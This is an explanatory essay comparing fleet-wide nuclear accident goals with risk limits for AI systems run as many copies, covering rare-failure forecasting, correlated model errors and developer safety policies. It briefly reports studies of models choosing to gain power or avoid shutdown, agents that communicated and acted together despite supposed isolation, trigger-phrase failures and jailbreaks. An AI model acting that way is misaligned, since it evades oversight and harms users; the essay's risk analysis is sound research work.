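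Early builders would use up much of any fixed allowance for accidents. Suppose governments agreed on no more than one core damage accident in 50 years worldwide, or 0.02 a year. If today's 417 reactors average 10⁻⁴ core damage accidents a year each, they already use twice the allowance. At the industry's figure of 2 × 10⁻⁵, they use 42%, which leaves room for about 1,200 new reactors at 10⁻⁵. Countries without reactors would reasonably ask why the United States and France should keep most of the allowance. One answer would be to reduce old plants' share as they retire, but a country planning its first reactor in 2035 would still depend on closures elsewhere.

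The same uncertainty would make compliance difficult to establish. The figure of 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year is an industry average for American plants, while the NRC's two-reactor site study estimated 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ for each reactor as it stood in 2012, including the risk from earthquakes and fires. Applied to all 94 American reactors, the first figure means one core damage accident in about 530 years, and the second means one in about 85 years. The fleet would therefore meet a national limit of one per century under the first estimate but not the second. Operating experience would not soon show which was right, because even if the true rate were three times the limit, the country would have a 55% chance of going 20 years without an accident.

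The case for a fleet goal has become stronger as governments plan to expand nuclear power. World Nuclear News' *Fresh record set for nuclear generation in 2025* reported in September 2026 that 38 countries had endorsed tripling world capacity by 2050, and that capacity would more than triple if every national target were met. Tripling would require roughly 1,250 reactors at today's average size of about 900 megawatts, and more if the units were smaller. The table assumes that the present 415 reactors stay in service or that similar ones replace them.

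| World fleet | Expected core damage accidents per year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| 415 reactors at 10⁻⁴ | 0.042 | 24 years |
| The same, plus 830 new reactors at 10⁻⁵ | 0.050 | 20 years |
| The same, plus 830 new reactors at 10⁻⁴ | 0.125 | 8 years |
| All 1,245 reactors at 10⁻⁵ | 0.012 | 80 years |

If new reactors are as safe as their designers calculate, tripling the fleet raises its total accident risk by a fifth, and old reactors account for most of that total. Spending money on improving the old reactors would then reduce risk more than a stricter rule for new designs. If a shared error makes the new reactors ten times as risky as calculated, the total triples. Someone checking only per-reactor goals would have no reason to compare these cases, because each reactor meets 10⁻⁴ in every row.

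Some members of the NRC's advisory committee had wanted core damage goals to follow the national number of reactors. A fleet figure would work better as a benchmark for planning. Every few years, a regulator could add up the core damage frequencies of all its reactors, publish the total with its uncertainty, and ask which assumptions or components would change many of the frequencies at once. A rising total would prompt a review of the rules but would not automatically close any plant. This would cost much less than a multi-unit PRA for every site, because most of the single-reactor results already exist. In a country like France, where one company runs a few standard designs, the search for shared defects would probably be more useful than the total.

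No authority could enforce even a benchmark worldwide. The IAEA advises and reviews, but governments license their own reactors. The agency could at least make the accident record easier to check. Member states report events at level 2 and above on its seven-level severity scale, but Rose and Sweeting found that the reports stay public for only 12 months, so they had to count the world's accidents from a newspaper's list.

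## From 2024: the same question for many deployed AI systems

Companies that offer artificial intelligence (AI) systems to the public also have to choose a unit for their safety limits. A developer trains a model, then runs thousands of copies at the same time, each serving many people. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that aviation regulators set limits per flight-hour and nuclear regulators per reactor-year. AI has no agreed equivalent. The table lists a possible one for each nuclear unit.

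| Nuclear power | Closest equivalent in AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| One demand on a safety system, such as starting a generator | One conversation or task | A task may be a single question or days of work |
| One reactor | One running copy of a model | A developer can start or stop a copy very quickly |
| One site | Copies that share servers, files or tools | Copies that are far apart can also share tools |
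| All reactors of one design | One model, with all its copies | The copies are far more alike than the reactors |
| All of one company's reactors | All of one developer's models | A new model may replace an old one within months |
| The world fleet | All developers' models | Nobody publishes a full list of running copies |

### One failure in a million conversations

Suppose a model fails harmfully in one conversation in a million, and its developer runs 50,000 copies that each handle 2,000 conversations a day, for a total of 100 million. These numbers are invented. The next table shows how often to expect a failure, depending on what one counts.

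| Unit | Conversations per day | Expected harmful failures |
|---|---|---|
| One user | 10 | One in 274 years |
| One running copy | 2,000 | One in 500 days |
| One model | 100 million | 100 a day |
| A developer with two such models | 200 million | 200 a day |
| Five such developers | 1 billion | 1,000 a day |

The user could reasonably consider the model safe, although it fails harmfully about every 14 minutes somewhere in the world. Whether 100 failures a day are acceptable depends on how much harm each one does. The benefits of the other conversations probably outweigh the harm if each failure wastes an hour of somebody's time, but even one failure a year would be too many if it could kill many people.

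A limit per conversation is much like the limit per kilowatt-hour that the NRC's advisory committee proposed in 1980. But a kilowatt-hour is a fixed amount of electricity, whereas a developer can divide work into conversations of any size. Splitting a task from one conversation into 100 raises the total allowance for the same work a hundredfold.

To keep this model to one harmful failure a year, the developer would need a much lower rate:

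1 failure ÷ (100 million conversations × 365 days) = 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ per conversation

Ordinary testing could not show that a model was this reliable. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million conversations without a failure. For the lower rate, it takes about 110 billion, which is three years of use by the public. At the original rate of one in a million, a test of 1,000 conversations would have a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

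### Forecasting from small tests

A tester can learn more by measuring how close each test came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models. A model's answers vary at random, so an ordinary test would record a question as safe after one refusal, even if the question produces a harmful answer one time in 10,000. The paper calls this chance the question's elicitation probability.

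Jones and most of the other researchers worked at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. They found that the highest elicitation probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of questions grows. To make a forecast, they convert each probability p into a score:

Score = −ln(−ln p)

They plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of questions that score at least as high, fit a straight line, and extend it to a larger number of questions. In the invented example below, the first two rows come from a test of 1,000 questions. Each tenfold increase in the number of questions halves −ln p, so the tester can calculate the other two rows.

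| Rank of question | −ln p | Chance of a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst in 100 | 10 | 0.005% | Measured |
| Worst in 1,000 | 5 | 0.7% | Measured |
| Worst in 10,000 | 2.5 | 8% | Forecast |
| Worst in 100,000 | 1.25 | 29% | Forecast |

Every question in the test has less than a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, but the forecast is that one of the first 100,000 questions from users will have about a 29% chance of producing one.

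The researchers also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when a model answers each of n questions once:

Chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × ... × (1 − pₙ)

This is the fleet calculation again, except that each question has its own probability. The chance of at least one harmful answer can be high even if each question is unlikely to produce one. With 10,000 questions that each have a one in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%.

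To test the method, the researchers had a model write up to 100,000 questions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts using between 100 and 1,000 of these questions and compared them with results from larger sets. Forecasts of the worst question's probability of getting a harmful answer were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 questions to forecast the result for 90,000. These forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful answer, made from 1,000 questions for sets of up to 500,000, were typically wrong by a factor of about 20, compared with about 300 for the simpler method.

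They also used multiple-choice questions to test whether a model would choose harmful actions, such as gaining power or avoiding being shut off, under different standing instructions from the developer. Forecasts of the highest probability of a harmful choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, or by 14 points where no instructions in the test had made the harmful choice the more likely one.

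These results are useful because ordinary tests miss the problem almost completely, but they are not precise enough to check a strict limit. If a forecast of 100 failures a day were wrong by a factor of 20, the true number could be 5 or 2,000. Most of the experiments also measured the chance that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence. A model can give the same information in many other words, so the true risk was higher than the forecast risk.

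Another problem is that Jones and colleagues tested forecasts only for sets up to about 1,000 times as large as the original test, because producing billions of questions would have cost too much. A single day of the invented model's use is 100,000 times as large as a test of 1,000 conversations. The researchers expect the method to work at that scale, which is plausible if the straight line continues, but they have not shown that it does. They also assumed that the public would ask the same kinds of questions as the testers, and that nobody would change their questions after seeing how the model responded.

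### Copies that share a defect

Copies of one model contain the same learned numbers, so if training has left a weakness in one, every copy has it, like components from the same faulty batch. Two copies may answer the same question differently because of random variation, but they are equally likely to answer it badly. This makes them more alike than the French reactors with cracked pipes, because each reactor's pipes had aged separately.

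Copies that share a defect still fail only when something triggers it, so they may not all fail at the same moment. If failures in the invented model are purely random, there will usually be between 80 and 120 a day. Now suppose the model fails only when it reads a particular phrase. On 99 days out of 100 nobody uses the phrase, but on the other day it is on a popular web page and turns up in one of every 10,000 conversations, so the model fails 10,000 times. The average is still 100 failures a day, or one in a million conversations, but a week's trial before release would have a 93% chance of missing the problem.

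Under a limit on the average rate, the two cases count the same, just as one accident at two reactors counts the same as two separate accidents in a tally of damaged cores. The large burst could be worse if, for instance, all the failures sent people to the same hospitals or damaged the same computer network.

Copies can also affect one another directly. METR and Redwood Research investigated about 1,200 OpenAI agents that had communicated and acted together, although they were supposed to be isolated in separate test environments (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

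### Different models, similar mistakes

Using generators from different manufacturers can reduce common-cause failures, and using AI models from several developers might do the same if the models make different errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how often models make the same errors. They used two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, one from 71 models and the other from 349. For each pair of models, they counted how often both had chosen the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

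| Collection | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 71 models, 14,042 questions | 60% | 33% |
| 349 models, 12,032 questions | 42% | 13% |

Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their companies and designs differed. Better models make fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors may therefore be common to all of them.

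The 60% is not a coupling factor, because it applies only after both models have failed. Suppose two models each answer 10% of questions wrongly. If their errors were independent and they guessed at random among three wrong answers, the second would repeat a given mistake by the first 0.1 × 0.33, or about 3%, of the time. If the second is instead wrong on half of the questions that the first gets wrong, and then agrees 60% of the time, the figure is:

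0.5 × 0.6 = 30%

Some of the agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key. Where the key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly would appear to share an error, which would affect accurate models most. The questions were also mostly tests of knowledge, so the results are only indirect evidence about dangerous behaviour.

Kim and colleagues simulated hiring by up to 20 firms, each of which ranked the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms had ranked people independently and at random, 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% received none. Part of the difference is reasonable, because the firms used the same job description and some applicants were presumably a poor match for it. But an applicant whom one model wrongly rejected would have had less chance at the other firms than the number of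 firms suggests.

Newer models still tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but a user would not know which one to believe. The vote did worse than the best model partly because of shared errors and partly because it counted weak models' answers equally with the best model's.

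Every model in a group can get the same question wrong, much as a strong earthquake can damage every reactor on a site. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models tested had answered wrongly. On seven of them, at least 36 models gave the same wrong answer. A company that uses a second model to check the first should therefore measure how often both miss the same error, instead of multiplying their error rates.

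### The unit in current rules

The main rules and policies mostly apply to individual models. Koessler and colleagues distinguish limits on the computing power used to train a model, on its capabilities, and on the risk it creates. Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to risk. Risk is what matters, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably. They recommend that companies use risk limits to help set capability limits, and then rely mainly on the capability limits.

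By the end of 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published policies with capability thresholds. The policies require a developer to add safeguards if its model passes a threshold, such as being able to help a beginner make a biological weapon. OpenAI issued a second version of its framework in April 2025 and Google DeepMind a third in September, according to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that works on risks from AI.

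An advantage of capability thresholds is that the number of conversations hardly matters while a model is below them. A model that cannot help a beginner make a weapon will not do so even in 100 million conversations. Once a model has that ability, safety depends on how often its safeguards fail and on the number of conversations. A developer that doubled its users would then double the expected number of safeguard failures without passing any new capability threshold.

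The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) partly accounts for scale. Developers can use the voluntary Code to show that they comply with European Union law, and its safety chapter covers the most advanced models. When developers assess risk, "model" generally means all the versions that together create the risk, including widely used versions and ones with few safeguards. Developers also have to consider how many people and businesses use the model, and whether it might collude with other AI systems.

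Developers must then decide whether each major risk from the model, and the overall risk, is acceptable. They must reduce any unacceptable risk before going ahead, which may mean restricting or recalling the model. But they can describe the risk in words, such as "moderate", instead of as a probability. A rating of "moderate" might stay the same even if use of the model doubled, which would normally raise a numerical estimate. The research centre CSET adds that developers choose how much risk to accept, but must do so in advance.

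The Code's approach is therefore most like a limit for all reactors of one design. It sets no limit on the total risk from one developer's models, or from all developers together. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the people who led the drafting said they had assumed that the duties for the most advanced models would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. If each company had one model and accepted a 1% chance per year that it would cause a particular disaster, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one such disaster would be about 5% a year with five companies and 14% with 15.

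The period over which harm is counted also matters. Koessler and colleagues suggest 12 months, which would fit companies' yearly planning. They note that this limit would leave out the harm if someone took several years to develop a biological weapon with a model's help. Reactor-years avoid this problem because a serious accident usually becomes obvious within days.

### Proposals for total risk

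Some safety regulators have combined separate limits into a total. Koessler and colleagues give the example of American rocket launches, which once had a risk limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: debris, poisonous gas and blast. The government replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three, about the same as their sum. The change was easy because one launch operator was responsible for all three dangers, whereas no single company is responsible for the total risk from AI.

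Of these documents, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes closest to setting a fleet goal. Earlier versions committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever competitors did. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, because the total risk depends on many developers. In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, the industry recommendations include "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The policy does not quantify "significantly", so 15 developers could each meet the recommendation while together adding a large risk.

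Anthropic also changed its own reporting to cover many models together. Every three to six months, it is to publish a report that assesses the overall risk from all its publicly available models and some that it uses internally. Anthropic (2026) describes these reports as quantifying risk across all its deployed models, but the policy has no formula for adding the risks together and no numerical limit on the total. A regulator that wanted a total for the industry could still start by asking every developer for such a report.

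GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains two of the reasons for the change. Anthropic argued that if it alone slowed down to add safeguards, less careful developers might take the lead. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had passed a threshold, because admitting it could require very burdensome measures or a pause. Both are good reasons to want industry-wide rules, but the first is a weaker reason for one developer to accept more risk, since every competitor could make the same argument.

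The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposes sorting AI systems into tiers by the harm they are expected to cause. This would take the size of the harm into account more directly than a capability threshold does, but it classifies each system separately. None of these documents sets a numerical limit on the total risk from all developers.

Such a limit would need to combine risks differently for different harms. The risks from accidental failures usually add up, but those from deliberate misuse may not. Suppose a criminal group has a 1% chance per year of carrying out an attack without AI, and a 3% chance with help from one or more of five similar models. The first model released to the public adds 2 percentage points, and the other four add nothing. Once all five are available, withdrawing any one would not reduce the risk, so each developer could correctly claim that its own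 model makes no difference, even though the five together have tripled the risk.

Anthropic's policy deals with this partly by requiring the company to acknowledge in its reports significant risks from its models, even if competitors' models pose similar ones. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on comparison with competitors, the company's board and an independent trust have to approve the report. Koessler and colleagues warn that including competitors' future models in the comparison could lead each developer to behave recklessly because it expects the others to. Dividing a total limit among the five developers, as some nuclear proposals did among reactors, would not solve the problem either, because the criminal group would still have a 3% chance if four of them withdrew their models.

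### Where the comparison breaks down

A nuclear company takes years to build a reactor, but an AI developer can change the number of running copies from hour to hour. In the invented case, the developer could spread the same conversations over 100,000 copies instead of 50,000. Each copy would then fail once in 1,000 days instead of once in 500, but the public would still experience 100 failures a day. The developer could therefore easily meet a limit per copy without making anyone safer. A limit for the whole model, or for a fixed amount of use, would avoid this problem.

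Risk estimates for AI are also much less reliable. Nuclear analysts can check their calculations against past accidents, whereas nobody has established how often AI systems cause catastrophic harm. Koessler and colleagues point to the small number of past incidents and the poor understanding of why models fail. Developers can measure how often a model gives a forbidden answer, but whether that leads to a disaster depends on who receives it and what else they would need to cause one. Multiplying a measured failure rate by 100 million conversations therefore gives the number of forbidden answers but not how many of them lead to catastrophe.

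People may also try to make an AI system fail. Unlike an earthquake, an attacker can search for weaknesses, changing a request until the safeguards fail. An attacker who publishes a method that works nearly every time, known as a jailbreak, can make a rare failure common within hours, and past failure rates are a poor guide to this kind of change.

On the other hand, an AI developer that runs its model on its own servers can often repair every copy at once, while EDF had to inspect and repair its reactors one at a time. In 2024 Anthropic described plans to detect new jailbreaks and quickly retrain the filters that block them. If the phrase in the earlier example caused failures at a steady rate and the developer fixed the problem in six hours, there would be 2,500 failures instead of 10,000. Monitoring after release is therefore more valuable for AI than similar monitoring would be for reactors,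 as long as the harm is small enough for the developer to learn from the first few failures.

An update can also introduce the same new defect everywhere at once, which gives developers a reason to test it on a small share of users first. If a developer lets people download a model and run it on their own computers, the developer cannot make them install a repair or return their copies.
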